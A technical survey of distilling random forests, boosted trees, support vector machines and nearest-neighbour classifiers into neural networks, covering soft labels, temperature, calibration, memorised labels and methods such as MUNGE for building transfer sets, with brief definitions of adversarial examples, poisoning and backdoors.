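# Distilling tree ensembles and other non-neural models into neural networks, and what attacks on the teacher do to the student

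## Teachers, students and why anyone turns a forest into a network

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers mostly use it to replace a large, slow model with a small, fast one that gives nearly the same answers. Both models are usually neural networks, but training the student requires only the teacher's answer for each input, so the teacher can also be a random forest, a set of boosted trees, a support vector machine or a nearest-neighbour classifier. Much less has been written about distillation from these non-neural teachers, which raises its own security problem. Researchers know a good deal about attacking both forests and networks, and a network that imitates a forest could have the weaknesses of either.

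The teacher can label an example with only the class it ranks first, called a hard label, or with its probability for every class, called a soft label. Soft labels hold more information. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) use the example of a photograph of a BMW. A good classifier gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a far smaller one, and the ratio between the two, which a hard label omits, reflects how the classifier generalises.

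The transfer set is the set of inputs that the teacher labels for the student. It can be the teacher's own training data or new inputs, including synthetic ones. The student is judged on accuracy, which is its agreement with the true labels, and on fidelity, which is its agreement with the teacher. The two can differ because fidelity includes agreement with the teacher's mistakes.

### The standard loss

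During training the student minimises a weighted sum of two penalties, one for missing the true label and one for departing from the teacher:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(y, q) \;+\; \alpha\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(T)}\,\|\,q^{(T)}\big)$$

Here $y$ is the true label, $q$ the student's probabilities and $p$ the teacher's. CE, the cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the true class. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$, which is zero when the two distributions match. $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. Moghadasi (2026), in *Cross-Paradigm Knowledge Distillation*, writes the same weighted sum with a random forest as the teacher, so the formula does not require a neural teacher.

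The superscript $(T)$ marks probabilities softened by a temperature $T$:

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

This amounts to dividing the log-odds by $T$ before turning them back into probabilities. If a teacher gives three classes the probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, they become roughly 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07 at $T=2$, and roughly 0.53, 0.30 and 0.17 at $T=4$. The ranking stays the same, but the small probabilities become large enough to affect the loss.

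The factor $T^2$ looks arbitrary and has a simple derivation. Write $z_i$ for the student's logits (the raw scores that a network turns into probabilities), $v_i$ for the teacher's and $N$ for the number of classes. The gradient of the second penalty, before the factor, is

$$\frac{1}{T}\big(q_i^{(T)}-p_i^{(T)}\big) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N T^2}\,(z_i - v_i)$$

where the approximation holds for large $T$ and logits that average zero on each input. A higher temperature therefore shrinks the teacher's influence by $1/T^2$, and multiplying by $T^2$ restores it. In the same limit, distillation is just least-squares matching of logits. Ba and Caruana (2014), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, trained their students that way from the start. Their reason was that cross-entropy on raw probabilities such as 0.9999 and 0.00004 all but ignores the small one, while the logits keep the two on a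 comparable scale.

An experiment by Hinton and colleagues on handwritten digits shows how much information soft labels can carry. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained on true labels alone made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft labels at temperature 20. The researchers then removed every 3 from the transfer set. After they corrected one bias term, the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, even though it had never seen a 3 in training, because the soft labels for other digits reflected how much each image resembled a 3. Both teacher and student were neural networks, however. A forest produces soft labels by a different process, and they may not be as informative.

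### Boxes, margins and neighbours

A decision tree classifies an input by a series of comparisons, each of one feature with one threshold, such as whether the income is below 30,000 or whether the applicant is older than 40. Each comparison cuts the space of inputs at right angles to an axis, and together the cuts divide the space into boxes. The tree's output is constant inside each box and jumps at the walls.

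Random forests and gradient-boosted trees are both tree ensembles, which combine many such trees. A random forest averages the trees' predictions. Each tree trains on its own random sample of the data, drawn with replacement, so some examples appear several times and others not at all. At each cut, the algorithm considers only a random subset of the features. The averaged prediction is still constant within boxes, but the boxes are smaller than those of a single tree. Gradient boosting fits a small tree, then fits each new tree to the errors that remain, for hundreds of rounds. Its prediction is the sum of the trees' outputs.

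A support vector machine separates two classes with the flat surface that leaves the widest margin on either side, and a function called a kernel lets that surface curve in the original space. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores the training examples instead of fitting a surface, and gives a new input the most common class among the few examples closest to it.

All of these models have a decision boundary, where the top-ranked class changes. A tree ensemble divides the input space into boxes and its boundary runs along their sides, while a neural network's boundary is usually smoother. In *Neural Network Conversion of Machine Learning Pipelines*, Sung, Silovsky and colleagues (2026) suggest that this difference partly explains why some of their student networks outperformed the forests they were trained to imitate.

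### What an attacker can do

Attacks also exploit the boundary. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, defines an adversarial example as a test input modified to make a model misclassify or misbehave. The change is often very small, just enough to push the input across the boundary. Researchers were fooling linear spam filters with such inputs in 2004, before deep learning.

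In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the training data or the training process so that the finished model misbehaves. A backdoor is a poisoned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger.

The difficulty of attacking a model depends on the attacker's access to it. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no such knowledge and can at most send inputs and read the outputs. Anything in between is grey-box. With distillation there are two models, and an attacker may have different access to each. A company might keep its forest on a server but ship the student inside a phone app, where anyone can inspect it. Or someone might poison the forest's training data without having any access to the student. Attack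 transfer, in which an adversarial example made for one model also fools another, is therefore a practical concern in either direction.

### Why convert a forest at all

Tree ensembles are a strong choice for tabular data. *Are We Shooting Flies with Cannons?* (2026), a comparison of intrusion detectors for 5G networks, describes them as widely used on such data and neural networks as still hard to apply to it. Converting a forest into a network replaces a model that suits the data with one that suits it less well, so the reason for converting has to be something other than accuracy.

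Some of the reasons are operational. An organisation that runs forests, linear models and networks side by side needs software for every kind of model on every kind of hardware. Sung and colleagues, at the defence contractor Raytheon BBN, want a single inference engine that runs all of them on GPUs, graphics chips that also speed up neural networks. Speed matters a great deal in web search, where a ranking model has to score many documents quickly. *Efficient and Effective Tree-based and Neural Learning to Rank* (2023) names decision forests and deep networks as the most common model classes in that field. *Distilled Neural Networks for Efficient Learning to Rank* (2022) cites a 2018 work subtitled "Replacing expensive regression forests with simple feed-forward networks", so proposals to swap one for the other go back at least that far.

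A student isn't strictly necessary for running models on a single engine or for GPU speed, though. In *A Tensor Compiler for Unified Machine Learning Prediction Serving*, Nakandala, Saur and colleagues (2020) present Hummingbird, a system that rewrites a trained tree as matrix arithmetic. One multiplication selects the feature that each node tests, and a comparison with the thresholds gives a row of zeros and ones. A second multiplication and an equality test find the single leaf whose path matches those results, and a third multiplication gives the leaf's class. This preserves the tree's decision rule and requires no further training. Nakandala and colleagues measured speedups of up to 3 times over hand-written GPU code and, for whole prediction pipelines, up to 1,200 times over existing frameworks.

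A network isn't always faster, either. When Moghadasi timed both on small datasets, the tree models took about 5 milliseconds and the distilled networks about 31. *Pocket Foundation Models* (2026) does the reverse, distilling large neural models for tables into boosted trees that can run on ordinary processors.

The better reasons for converting a forest into a network concern training. Gradient descent can adjust all the parts of a network together, but a forest in the middle of a system blocks this because its output is flat almost everywhere and has no useful gradient. Compiling the trees exactly does not help, since the compiled version is equally flat. Sung and colleagues plan to convert each component of a pipeline, chain the results into one network and optimise it as a whole, but their experiments converted only the forest at the end of the pipeline.

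Updating on new data runs into the same obstacle. *DeepGBM* (Ke, Xu and colleagues, 2019) addresses tasks like predicting clicks on advertisements, where data arrives continuously and its distribution shifts. Popular boosting libraries can adjust the values in the leaves without moving the cuts, but Ke and colleagues found the results far below satisfactory. The alternative is to retrain from scratch, which they report Facebook had to do every day for a system that fed the outputs of boosted trees into a linear model. *DeepGBM* instead distils the boosted trees into a network once and then keeps updating the network. These updates can move the student away from its teacher, which matters for any claim about what it inherited.

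Researchers have measured how conversion affects accuracy with non-neural teachers. Sung and colleagues distilled random forests into networks on 100 public tasks, and 55% of the students did at least as well as their forests. The median difference was almost zero, but because of a few bad failures, the students averaged 2.66% below their teachers. These results are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best of 600 network configurations for each task; the best single configuration did another 0.9% worse on average. Moghadasi's results are less encouraging. Across four small classification datasets, networks distilled from a random forest averaged 94.3% accuracy, while compact networks trained directly on the true labels averaged 98.1%. None of the datasets had more than 1,797 examples, so the gap is weak evidence about larger problems, but it is a reason not to assume that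 a forest's labels will improve a network.

### How the teachers became neural

The earliest work in this line was about ensembles, and the type of model they contained mattered fairly little. In the 1990s Craven and Shavlik extracted rules and trees from trained networks, and Domingos trained a single rule learner on examples that an ensemble had labelled. In 2000 Zeng and Martinez, in *Using A Neural Network to Approximate An Ensemble of Classifiers*, trained one network on the vote shares of an ensemble of neural networks, to save storage and computation. They argued that the method would work unchanged for any ensemble that takes a simple vote, including forests, but did not test this.

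Rich Caruana's group at Cornell used mixed teachers. In *Ensemble Selection from Libraries of Models*, Caruana, Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues trained thousands of models with different learning algorithms and built an ensemble by repeatedly adding whichever model improved it most. These ensembles performed very well, but Caruana (2007), in *Model Compression*, a recorded talk covering trees, support vector machines, boosting and nearest neighbours, calls them "too complex for many applications". Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) had already published a solution, also titled *Model Compression*, with hearing aids and handheld computers among the intended uses. They passed unlabelled data through the ensemble and trained a small network on its output scores. According to Ba and Caruana, the networks had 1,000 times fewer parameters and were often just as accurate. According to the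 talk's slide titles, listed in VideoLectures' *Model Compression* (2007), compression retained 97% of the ensemble's accuracy. These results came from largely non-neural teachers and predate the word "distillation" in its present sense.

Hinton and colleagues introduced the term "distillation" and the use of a softmax temperature for it in 2015. They credited Caruana's group with the idea and showed that its logit matching was a special case of their own method. All their teachers were neural networks, and the field followed them. More than a decade later, Moghadasi and *Pocket Foundation Models* both describe the existing research as overwhelmingly network to network. As a result, most security measurements of distilled models also come from neural teachers, and applying each finding to forests requires a separate argument.

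Ba and Caruana point out that a perfect mimic makes exactly the same predictions as its teacher, mistakes included, so every input that fools the teacher would also fool the student. A standard network cannot mimic a forest perfectly, because its output changes continuously while the forest's jumps at the walls of its boxes. Even a student that agrees closely with its teacher on ordinary test inputs may still differ from it very close to the decision boundary, where the smallest adversarial changes take effect. We therefore need to ask what a network copies when it trains on the outputs of a forest or another non-neural model, and whether it copies the teacher's weak points.

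## How non-neural teachers produce soft labels

A neural classifier computes its soft labels from logits, which can be divided by a temperature. Non-neural teachers compute probabilities in other ways. Each method distorts the soft labels differently, for example by producing exact zeros, and the student trains on the distorted labels.

Researchers usually judge such probabilities by their calibration. A classifier is well calibrated if, among the inputs to which it gives a class probability of 0.8, about 80% belong to that class. Good calibration alone doesn't make a good teacher. *Random Forest Calibration* (Shaker and Hüllermeier, 2025) points out that a model that gives every input the overall class frequencies is perfectly calibrated. A student would learn only those frequencies from it. But a badly calibrated teacher gives the student systematically wrong targets. The calibration studies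 below measured non-neural models as classifiers and did not train students on them, so their relevance to distillation is an inference.

### Votes and leaf frequencies

Each box of a decision tree corresponds to a leaf, where a path of comparisons ends. Write $f_t(x)$ for the share of positive training examples in the leaf that input $x$ reaches in tree $t$, and $B$ for the number of trees. A forest can average these shares, or it can round each one to a vote and count the votes:

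$$p_{\text{leaf}}(x)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{t=1}^{B} f_t(x) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{vote}}(x)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{t=1}^{B}\mathrm{round}\big(f_t(x)\big)$$

Averaged leaf frequencies and vote shares agree when every tree grows until its leaves contain only one class, because each $f_t$ is then 0 or 1. With shallower trees, they can differ widely. Suppose 70% of the examples in some region are positive and every tree has a leaf that roughly covers it. The averaged leaf frequency is about 0.7, but every tree votes positive, so the vote share is 1.0. Similarly, Olson and Wyner (2018), in *Making Sense of Random Forest Probabilities*, note that when trees are highly correlated, vote shares go to 0 or 1 whatever the true probability is. *From Uncertainty to Precision* (2024) also says that averaged leaf frequencies should be better calibrated than votes. Before distilling a forest, it helps to check which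 of the two the software returns.

Averaging does not guarantee good probabilities either. Olson and Wyner simulated 1,000 training examples with 50 features, of which only the first mattered. The chance of a positive label was 0.3 when that feature was below zero and 0.7 otherwise. A forest that considered one random feature at each cut gave probabilities too close to 0.5, while one that considered 30 gave probabilities centred on 0.3 and 0.7. Both reached the lowest possible error rate, 30%, so one could not tell from their accuracy that the first would produce poor soft labels. These probabilities were vote shares, but averaging leaf frequencies gave the same qualitative result.

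Their explanation is that a forest is close to a weighted nearest-neighbour method. The forest's predicted probability of the positive class is $\sum_i w_i(x)\,y_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 for a positive training example and 0 for a negative one, and the weight $w_i(x)$ grows with the number of trees in which example $i$ shares a leaf with $x$. If most splits are on irrelevant features, the leaves mix examples from both sides of the true class boundary, and the weighted average moves away from 0 and 1.

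Deep trees can cause the opposite error, overconfidence. Their smaller leaves separate unlike inputs better, but each leaf's class frequencies come from fewer examples. On synthetic data with two features and overlapping classes, Shaker and Hüllermeier found the best calibration at a maximum depth of 4 and worse calibration at 2 and 8. Forests with default settings gave probabilities that were too extreme when the classes overlapped heavily and there were few features. With more features, the trees differed more and the problem shrank. A forest can therefore be overconfident or underconfident depending on its settings and data, so no single correction will suit all forests.

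Tuning helps a lot. On 30 real datasets, Shaker and Hüllermeier's tuned forests performed about as well as, or better than, the best methods for correcting probabilities after training. In *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025), a forest trained on noisy features had an expected calibration error of 17.3 percentage points, which is the average gap between its probabilities and the observed frequencies. Recalibration cut this to 3.4 points.

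### Boosted scores, margins and neighbour counts

Boosted trees produce a score before they produce a probability. With two classes, the score is a starting constant plus the output of every tree, and a sigmoid converts it:

$$F(x)=F_0+\sum_{m=1}^{M} f_m(x) \qquad\qquad p(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-F(x)}}$$

Here $f_m(x)$ is the value stored in the leaf that $x$ reaches in tree $m$. A score of 2.0 gives a probability of 0.88. With more than two classes, the model computes one sum per class and passes the sums through a softmax, as a neural network does.

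Boosted trees gained a reputation for poor calibration in the 2000s. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) showed in *Predicting good probabilities with supervised learning* that boosted trees push probabilities away from 0 and 1. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* examines this distortion in AdaBoost, an early boosting algorithm that minimises an exponential loss. In that paper, training with log-loss (the cross-entropy on true labels) worked well for trees with a single split but poorly for full trees.

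Current libraries usually train trees of limited depth with log-loss, and the old result does not describe them well. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) compared 21 classifiers on two-class tabular tasks without recalibration. CatBoost, a boosted-tree library, ranked second on log-loss, behind a neural foundation model. Recalibrating CatBoost generally made its log-loss worse, perhaps partly because the calibrator needed held-out data, which left less for training.

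*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison of recalibration methods. Its experiments on two-class tables used eight models, six of them non-neural, on 104 datasets. The best method beat about 60% of its rivals in an average experiment, and leaving the probabilities unchanged beat about 50%, so there was little to gain. On tables with more classes, the best method beat nearly 70% and leaving the probabilities unchanged beat fewer than half, so the case for recalibrating the teacher is stronger there. Methods that sort probabilities into bins did badly, and they would also be an odd choice for distillation because they give the same label to inputs to which the teacher gave different probabilities.

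A support vector machine has no probabilities of its own. It outputs a score $s(x)$, which is positive on one side of the boundary and negative on the other and grows in size with distance from it. Platt scaling, which John Platt introduced in 1999, fits a sigmoid to these scores:

$$p(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\,s(x)+b)}}$$

Platt scaling chooses $a$ and $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy on labelled examples, preferably ones that the support vector machine did not train on. In a 2005 conference poster, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil listed support vector machines and boosted trees as not well calibrated. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that, after recalibration, these two and random forests gave the best probabilities of all the methods they tested. A student of a Platt-scaled machine learns a squashed version of the distance to the boundary, and the rest of the soft label depends on $a$ and $b$.

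For a nearest-neighbour classifier, the probability of class $c$ is $k_c/k$, where $k_c$ is how many of the $k$ nearest training examples belong to that class. With $k=5$, the only possible values are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Manokhin and Grønhaug found that nearest-neighbour classifiers ranked close to the bottom on log-loss, often below a model that predicts the same class frequencies for every input. They suggest that the method too often gives the true class a probability of zero, which log-loss penalises very heavily.

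### Temperature without log-odds

Temperature is easy to apply to boosted trees because their score is already the log-odds. Dividing by $T=4$ turns a score of 2.0 into 0.5 and lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.62. The same division works for a Platt-scaled support vector machine, whose log-odds are $a\,s(x)+b$.

A forest or a nearest-neighbour classifier provides only a probability, so the log-odds must be computed from it. A forest's 0.9 corresponds to log-odds of $\ln(0.9/0.1)\approx 2.20$. Dividing by 4 gives 0.55, which converts back to a probability of 0.63. Berta and colleagues likewise apply temperature to log-probabilities throughout *CalArena*, because many models output only probabilities. On image classifiers, where the original logits were also available, using the probabilities was never significantly worse than using the logits, though those classifiers were neural and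 rarely output an exact zero.

Forests often output exact zeros, because a class gets probability zero whenever no tree supports it. The log-odds for that class are then minus infinity, so matching logits by least squares fails. Raising the temperature does not help, since zero to any positive power is still zero. The Kullback–Leibler penalty stays finite, because a class with teacher probability zero adds nothing to the sum. But a softmax cannot output exactly zero, so training keeps pushing the student's logit for that class downwards.

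The usual remedy is clipping, which replaces every probability below a small floor $\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon$ and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A high temperature magnifies the effect of the floor. If all the trees in a two-class forest agree, then at $T=4$ the losing class gets a soft label of about 15% with $\varepsilon=0.001$ and about 3% with $\varepsilon=0.000001$. On an easy dataset the trees may agree on most inputs, and the choice of $\varepsilon$ sets the soft label for all of those. With 500 fully grown trees the smallest non-zero probability is 0.002, so a floor far below that has no basis in the votes.

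This coarseness also erases the ratios between small probabilities that make a network's soft labels informative. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 2 to which a network assigns a one-in-a-million probability of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion probability of being a 7. A forest of 500 fully grown trees would almost certainly assign zero to both classes, and clipping would then replace both zeros with the same value. Hinton and colleagues also allow either an arithmetic or a geometric mean of an ensemble's predictions as the soft label. For fully grown trees, only the arithmetic mean makes sense, because a single tree that assigns zero to a class makes the geometric mean for that class zero.

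The Laplace correction prevents zero probabilities in the trees' leaves. It adds one imaginary example of each class to every leaf, so a two-class leaf with one real example gives probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 instead of 1 and 0. If 90% of such trees favour a class, the forest gives that class a probability of 0.63, almost exactly what 0.9 becomes at $T=4$. Earlier studies reported that the correction harmed forests, but Shaker and Hüllermeier found that it significantly improved log-loss and expected calibration error.

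### Memorised labels

All of this assumes that the forest labels inputs it was not trained on. The most convenient transfer set for distillation is the teacher's own training data, but on that data a forest's probabilities partly reproduce the training labels.

Each tree trains on $n$ examples drawn with replacement from a dataset of size $n$. The chance that a given example is missing from the draw is $(1-1/n)^n$, which is close to $e^{-1}\approx 0.368$, so about 63.2% of the trees train on it. As Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Randomization as Regularization*, note, a tree grown until each leaf holds a single example must return the recorded label of any example in its sample. The remaining 36.8% of trees have to judge the example from others like it. If a share $q$ of them votes for the recorded label, its average vote share across the whole forest is

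$$0.632+0.368\,q$$

Suppose the recorded label is wrong and only 20% of the trees that did not train on the example vote for it. The full forest still gives the wrong label a probability of $0.632+0.368\times 0.2\approx 0.71$. If none of those trees voted for it, the wrong label would still average 63%. With 100 trees and two classes, the chance that an example appears in at least half of the bootstrap samples is above 99%, so the forest will nearly always repeat the recorded label. Temperature cannot correct this, because at $T=4$ the 0.71 becomes 0.55, which still favours the wrong class.

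Memorisation also distorts the soft labels of correctly labelled examples. An ambiguous example, on which the other trees split evenly, gets 0.82 for its recorded label and looks like a fairly clear case. The formula compresses the other trees' vote share for the recorded label, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1, into the range from 0.632 to 1. It assumes fully grown trees, and a forest with larger leaves memorises less because each leaf averages several examples.

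The same gap appears in real forests. *Storms prediction* (2008) reports that a forest separated the two classes almost perfectly on its training data, but much less well when each example's probability came only from trees that had not trained on it. In *Syntactic Patterns and Stylistic Functions in Narrative Prose* (2026), a forest classifying text had a macro-F1 score (a measure of accuracy averaged over the classes) of 1.00 on its training data and 0.947 on held-out data. The forest still beat logistic regression and a linear support vector machine on the held-out data. Memorisation does little harm to a forest that only has to classify new inputs, so it is easy to miss until someone uses the forest as a teacher.

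Out-of-bag predictions avoid the problem at almost no cost. For each training example, they average only the trees whose samples left it out:

$$p_{\text{oob}}(x_i)=\frac{1}{|O_i|}\sum_{t\in O_i} f_t(x_i)$$

where $O_i$ is the set of those trees. In a forest of 500 there are about 184 of them, so the labels are somewhat noisier, but nobody has to train anything again. The mislabelled example now gets 0.2 for its wrong label. The student's loss usually includes the recorded label too, and at $T=1$ the two parts combine into a single target. With a weight of 0.7 on the teacher, that target is 0.79 for the wrong class with the full forest's label and 0.44 with the out-of-bag label. The switch is enough to change which class the student learns.

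Most other teachers need out-of-fold labels. The engineer splits the training data into, say, five parts, trains a teacher on four and uses it to label the fifth, then repeats this until every part has labels. Boosted trees need these labels because each new tree corrects the remaining errors on the training examples, and with enough rounds the ensemble can fit even the wrong labels. For a nearest-neighbour teacher, it is enough to leave each example out of its own neighbour count. Otherwise the example is its own closest neighbour, and with $k=5$ its recorded label always gets a probability of at least 0.2.

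Both kinds of label reduce the student's fidelity to the teacher. The model in use is still the full forest, which assigns 0.71 to the wrong class, so a student trained on 0.2 disagrees with it at that point by design. That disagreement is desirable when the wrong label is an accident, and it also matters when an attacker planted the label.

### Do soft labels help the student?

The strongest recent argument for out-of-fold labels concerns neural teachers. *Pocket Foundation Models* distils tabular foundation models, which are pretrained networks that take the whole training table as input for each prediction. If the example to label is already in that table, the model can look up its class. On a five-class dataset, such a teacher put more than 99.9% of its probability on the recorded class of examples in its table, but typically spread noticeable probability over two or three classes for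 other examples. The paper used five-fold labelling to prevent this lookup, and using three or ten folds made no detectable difference to the students. Forests have a milder form of the same problem, because at least 36.8% of their trees cannot look up a given example's class.

The paper calls out-of-fold labelling mandatory, but its ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time, contains no run without it. The case for it therefore rests on the mechanism and on the visibly collapsed labels. The ablation also shows that soft labels do not automatically improve a student. On five small two-class datasets, neural students trained with the full recipe reached an average AUC (the chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one) of 0.829. When the researchers set the weight on the teacher's soft labels to zero, the average rose to 0.863. However,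 there was only one run per dataset, and a two-class soft label is a single number, so it has no information about which wrong class is more plausible.

Zeng and Martinez compared soft and hard labels more directly in 2000. They trained ensembles of ten classifiers on 16 public datasets, giving each classifier its own random sample of the data, as in a random forest. They then generated 500 synthetic inputs per ensemble and gave each input both soft and hard labels. The soft label for class $j$ was $V_j/K$, where $V_j$ is the number of votes for the class and $K$ is the size of the ensemble. The hard label was the class with the most votes. Student networks trained on soft labels agreed with the ensemble on 93.7% of test examples, compared with 91.6% for those trained on hard labels and 88.5% for those trained only on the original data.

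Vote shares gave higher agreement than hard labels on 14 of the 16 datasets, equal agreement on one and lower agreement on one. They also raised average accuracy, though by less, from 78.1% with hard labels to 78.8%. The ensemble itself averaged 78.9%. The inputs were synthetic, so the ensembles had not memorised labels for them.

The ensemble members, however, were small neural networks, with smooth outputs much like the student's. The experiment is good evidence that vote shares contain information a student can use, but it doesn't show whether a network can match the votes of trees equally well.

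## Choosing the inputs that the teacher labels

A student network learns how a forest votes only on the transfer set, the inputs that the forest labels. When both models are networks, engineers can also train the student to match the teacher's internal layers. A forest, a support vector machine or a nearest-neighbour classifier has no such layers, so the student learns only from inputs and the teacher's outputs. Far from any input in the transfer set, the student's output can differ widely from the teacher's, which matters when someone attacks either model.

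Labels, at least, are cheap. As Liu, Fusi and Mackey (2018) point out in *Model Compression with Generative Adversarial Networks*, nobody can look up the true label of an invented input, but anyone with access to the teacher can run it on whatever input they like. The hard part is choosing inputs that resemble the ones the student will meet in use. Fakoor, Mueller and colleagues (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Simple Models for Tabular Data via Augmented Distillation*, put this as a bound:

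$$D_p(f,g)\;\le\;\hat D_q(f,g)\;+\;\sqrt{\frac{V-\log\delta}{m}}\;+\;\lVert p-q\rVert_1$$

Here $D_p(f,g)$ is the average disagreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, between teacher $f$ and student $g$ on real inputs, which follow a distribution $p$. $\hat D_q(f,g)$ is their average disagreement on the $m$ inputs of the transfer set, which follow a distribution $q$. $V$ measures how flexible the student is, and the bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. A larger transfer set shrinks the middle term, and better training can shrink the first, but neither affects the last term, the distance between $p$ and $q$. When the two distributions do not overlap, that distance is 2, and the bound guarantees nothing because disagreement cannot exceed 1.

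### Real inputs

The teacher's own training inputs come from the right distribution, and Sung and colleagues used only these inputs for their 100 random forests. But the number of training inputs is fixed, and the labels a forest gives them are partly memorised.

Fresh unlabelled data has neither problem. Fakoor and colleagues tested it on three regression datasets by training the teacher on 20% of the training data and treating the other 80% as unlabelled. Students improved more when the teacher labelled these real inputs than when it labelled synthetic ones. Unlabelled tabular data is rarer than unlabelled images or text, but an engineer replacing a deployed forest may be able to log the inputs it receives.

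### Why random inputs miss the data

The simplest synthetic input takes a random value for each feature, anywhere between that feature's minimum and maximum. This can work when there are few features. Suppose every feature runs from 0 to 1 and an important group of examples lies in a box that is 0.2 wide in each feature. With three features the box fills $0.2^3=0.008$ of the space, and about 800 of 100,000 uniform points land inside it. With ten features it fills

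$$0.2^{10}\approx 1.02\times10^{-7}$$

or about one ten-millionth of the space. The expected number of hits among 100,000 points is then 0.01, and the chance that every point misses is 99%. It takes nearly 10 million points to expect one hit. Yet the box covers a fifth of every feature's range. To fill even 1% of the ten-feature space, a box would have to cover 63% of each range.

Uniform points easily reach the leaves of individual trees. A leaf at depth three, for example, restricts at most three features, however many others there are. But almost all the points that land in it have combinations of the other features that never occur in practice, and the student uses its capacity to match the forest's arbitrary outputs there. Bodensteiner (2020) rejects uniform sampling for this reason in *Knowledge distillation*, a master's thesis on compressing arbitrary classifiers into networks. Sung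 and colleagues also call it potentially suboptimal, though they think it could help to smooth the student.

Sampling each feature from its own distribution in the training data works better. Zeng and Martinez did this for the 500 synthetic inputs they gave each ensemble. For a categorical feature, they drew each value as often as it occurs in the data. For a continuous feature, they divided the range into ten equal intervals, chose an interval by its frequency and interpolated a value within it. They also set a quota for each class, based on how the ensemble labelled the original data, and discarded any input whose class had already met its quota.

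This method's weakness is that it ignores how features vary together. Suppose half of the real examples lie in the ten-feature box and the other half lie outside its range on every feature. Each sampled feature falls within the box's range with probability 0.5, so all ten do with probability $0.5^{10}\approx 0.001$. About 98 of 100,000 synthetic points land in the box, compared with 50,000 of 100,000 real examples. About 99.8% of the synthetic points mix features from the two groups and resemble neither group.

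### MUNGE

Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil designed MUNGE for their 2006 work on model compression to keep those relations between features. It builds new inputs by exchanging values between training examples that are already close together. In Bodensteiner's account, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Put the numeric features on a common scale and find each training example's nearest neighbour. For categorical features, the distance is the number of features on which two examples differ.
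2. Make a copy of the training inputs, without labels.
3. Go through the copy one example and one feature at a time. With probability $p$, the swap probability, exchange the feature's value with the neighbour's. Categorical values change places exactly, while numeric values change places with some noise.
4. Add the altered copy to the transfer set and return to step 2, until the set is large enough.

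The noise comes from a normal distribution. If examples $A$ and $B$ have values $x_A$ and $x_B$ for a feature, their new values are

$$x_A' \sim \mathcal N\!\left(x_B,\ \sigma^2\right)\qquad x_B' \sim \mathcal N\!\left(x_A,\ \sigma^2\right)\qquad \sigma=\frac{|x_A-x_B|}{s}$$

where the variance parameter $s$ controls the spread. A larger $s$ means less noise.

For example, two loan applicants might be nearest neighbours. $A$ is 40, earns 30,000 and rents, while $B$ is 44, earns 36,000 and owns a home. With $s=2$, the 4-year age gap gives $\sigma=2$. If age and housing are randomly selected for a swap but income is not, $A$'s new age, say 45, comes from a normal distribution centred on 44, and $B$'s, say 39, comes from one centred on 40. The transfer set gains a homeowner of 45 who earns 30,000 and a tenant of 39 who earns 36,000. Neither was in the data, but both are plausible, and the forest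 labels them. If the two applicants had been the same age, $\sigma$ would have been zero and the swap would have left their ages unchanged. Features that are constant among neighbours therefore stay constant in the synthetic data.

The thesis describes a swap, but its printed pseudocode overwrites $A$'s value first and then centres $B$'s draw on the new value. In the example, an implementation that follows the pseudocode would centre $B$'s new age on 45 instead of 40, and both applicants would end up in their mid-forties.

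Each pass starts from the original data, because repeated swaps would otherwise move the points further from it. With 1,000 training examples, 100 passes give a transfer set of 100,000. Bodensteiner recommends that size as a default, with $p=0.1$ and $s=1$.

A swap probability this low leaves many copies unchanged. When the algorithm visits an example with ten features at $p=0.1$, it changes none of them with probability $0.9^{10}\approx 0.35$. If the example is not the nearest neighbour of any other example, it gets only one visit per pass, and about a third of its copies enter the transfer set as exact training inputs. With four features, the share is about two thirds. A forest gives those copies its memorised labels, including wrong ones, so it makes sense to discard the copies or give them out-of-bag labels. Altered copies can also keep a memorised label if they stay in the same leaves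 as the original.

The thesis is one of the few direct tests of MUNGE with non-neural teachers and neural students. Bodensteiner distilled seven boosted ensembles, seven support vector machines and five random forests, each on its own two-class dataset with 100,000 synthetic inputs. All 19 students made fewer errors than networks trained directly on the data, and 17 came within one percentage point of their teacher's error rate. The largest gap was on an electricity dataset, where the boosted trees had an error rate of 5.4% and the student 15.1%. Using more synthetic inputs narrowed that gap but didn't close it. The dataset has 45,312 examples and only eight features, so high dimensionality is unlikely to fully explain the gap.

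### Learned generators

MUNGE takes its new values from a single neighbour, whereas a trained model can generate inputs based on the whole dataset. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains one network to produce synthetic inputs and another to tell them from real ones. Liu and colleagues used a GAN to distil forests of 500 trees, though into single decision trees rather than neural networks. On a telescope dataset, the forest had an AUC of 0.935 and a single tree trained on the true labels had 0.785. Trees trained on the forest's labels reached 0.895 with the original inputs, 0.909 with MUNGE and 0.918 with the GAN. The MUNGE figure is the best over all the settings they tried, so the comparison favoured MUNGE if anything.

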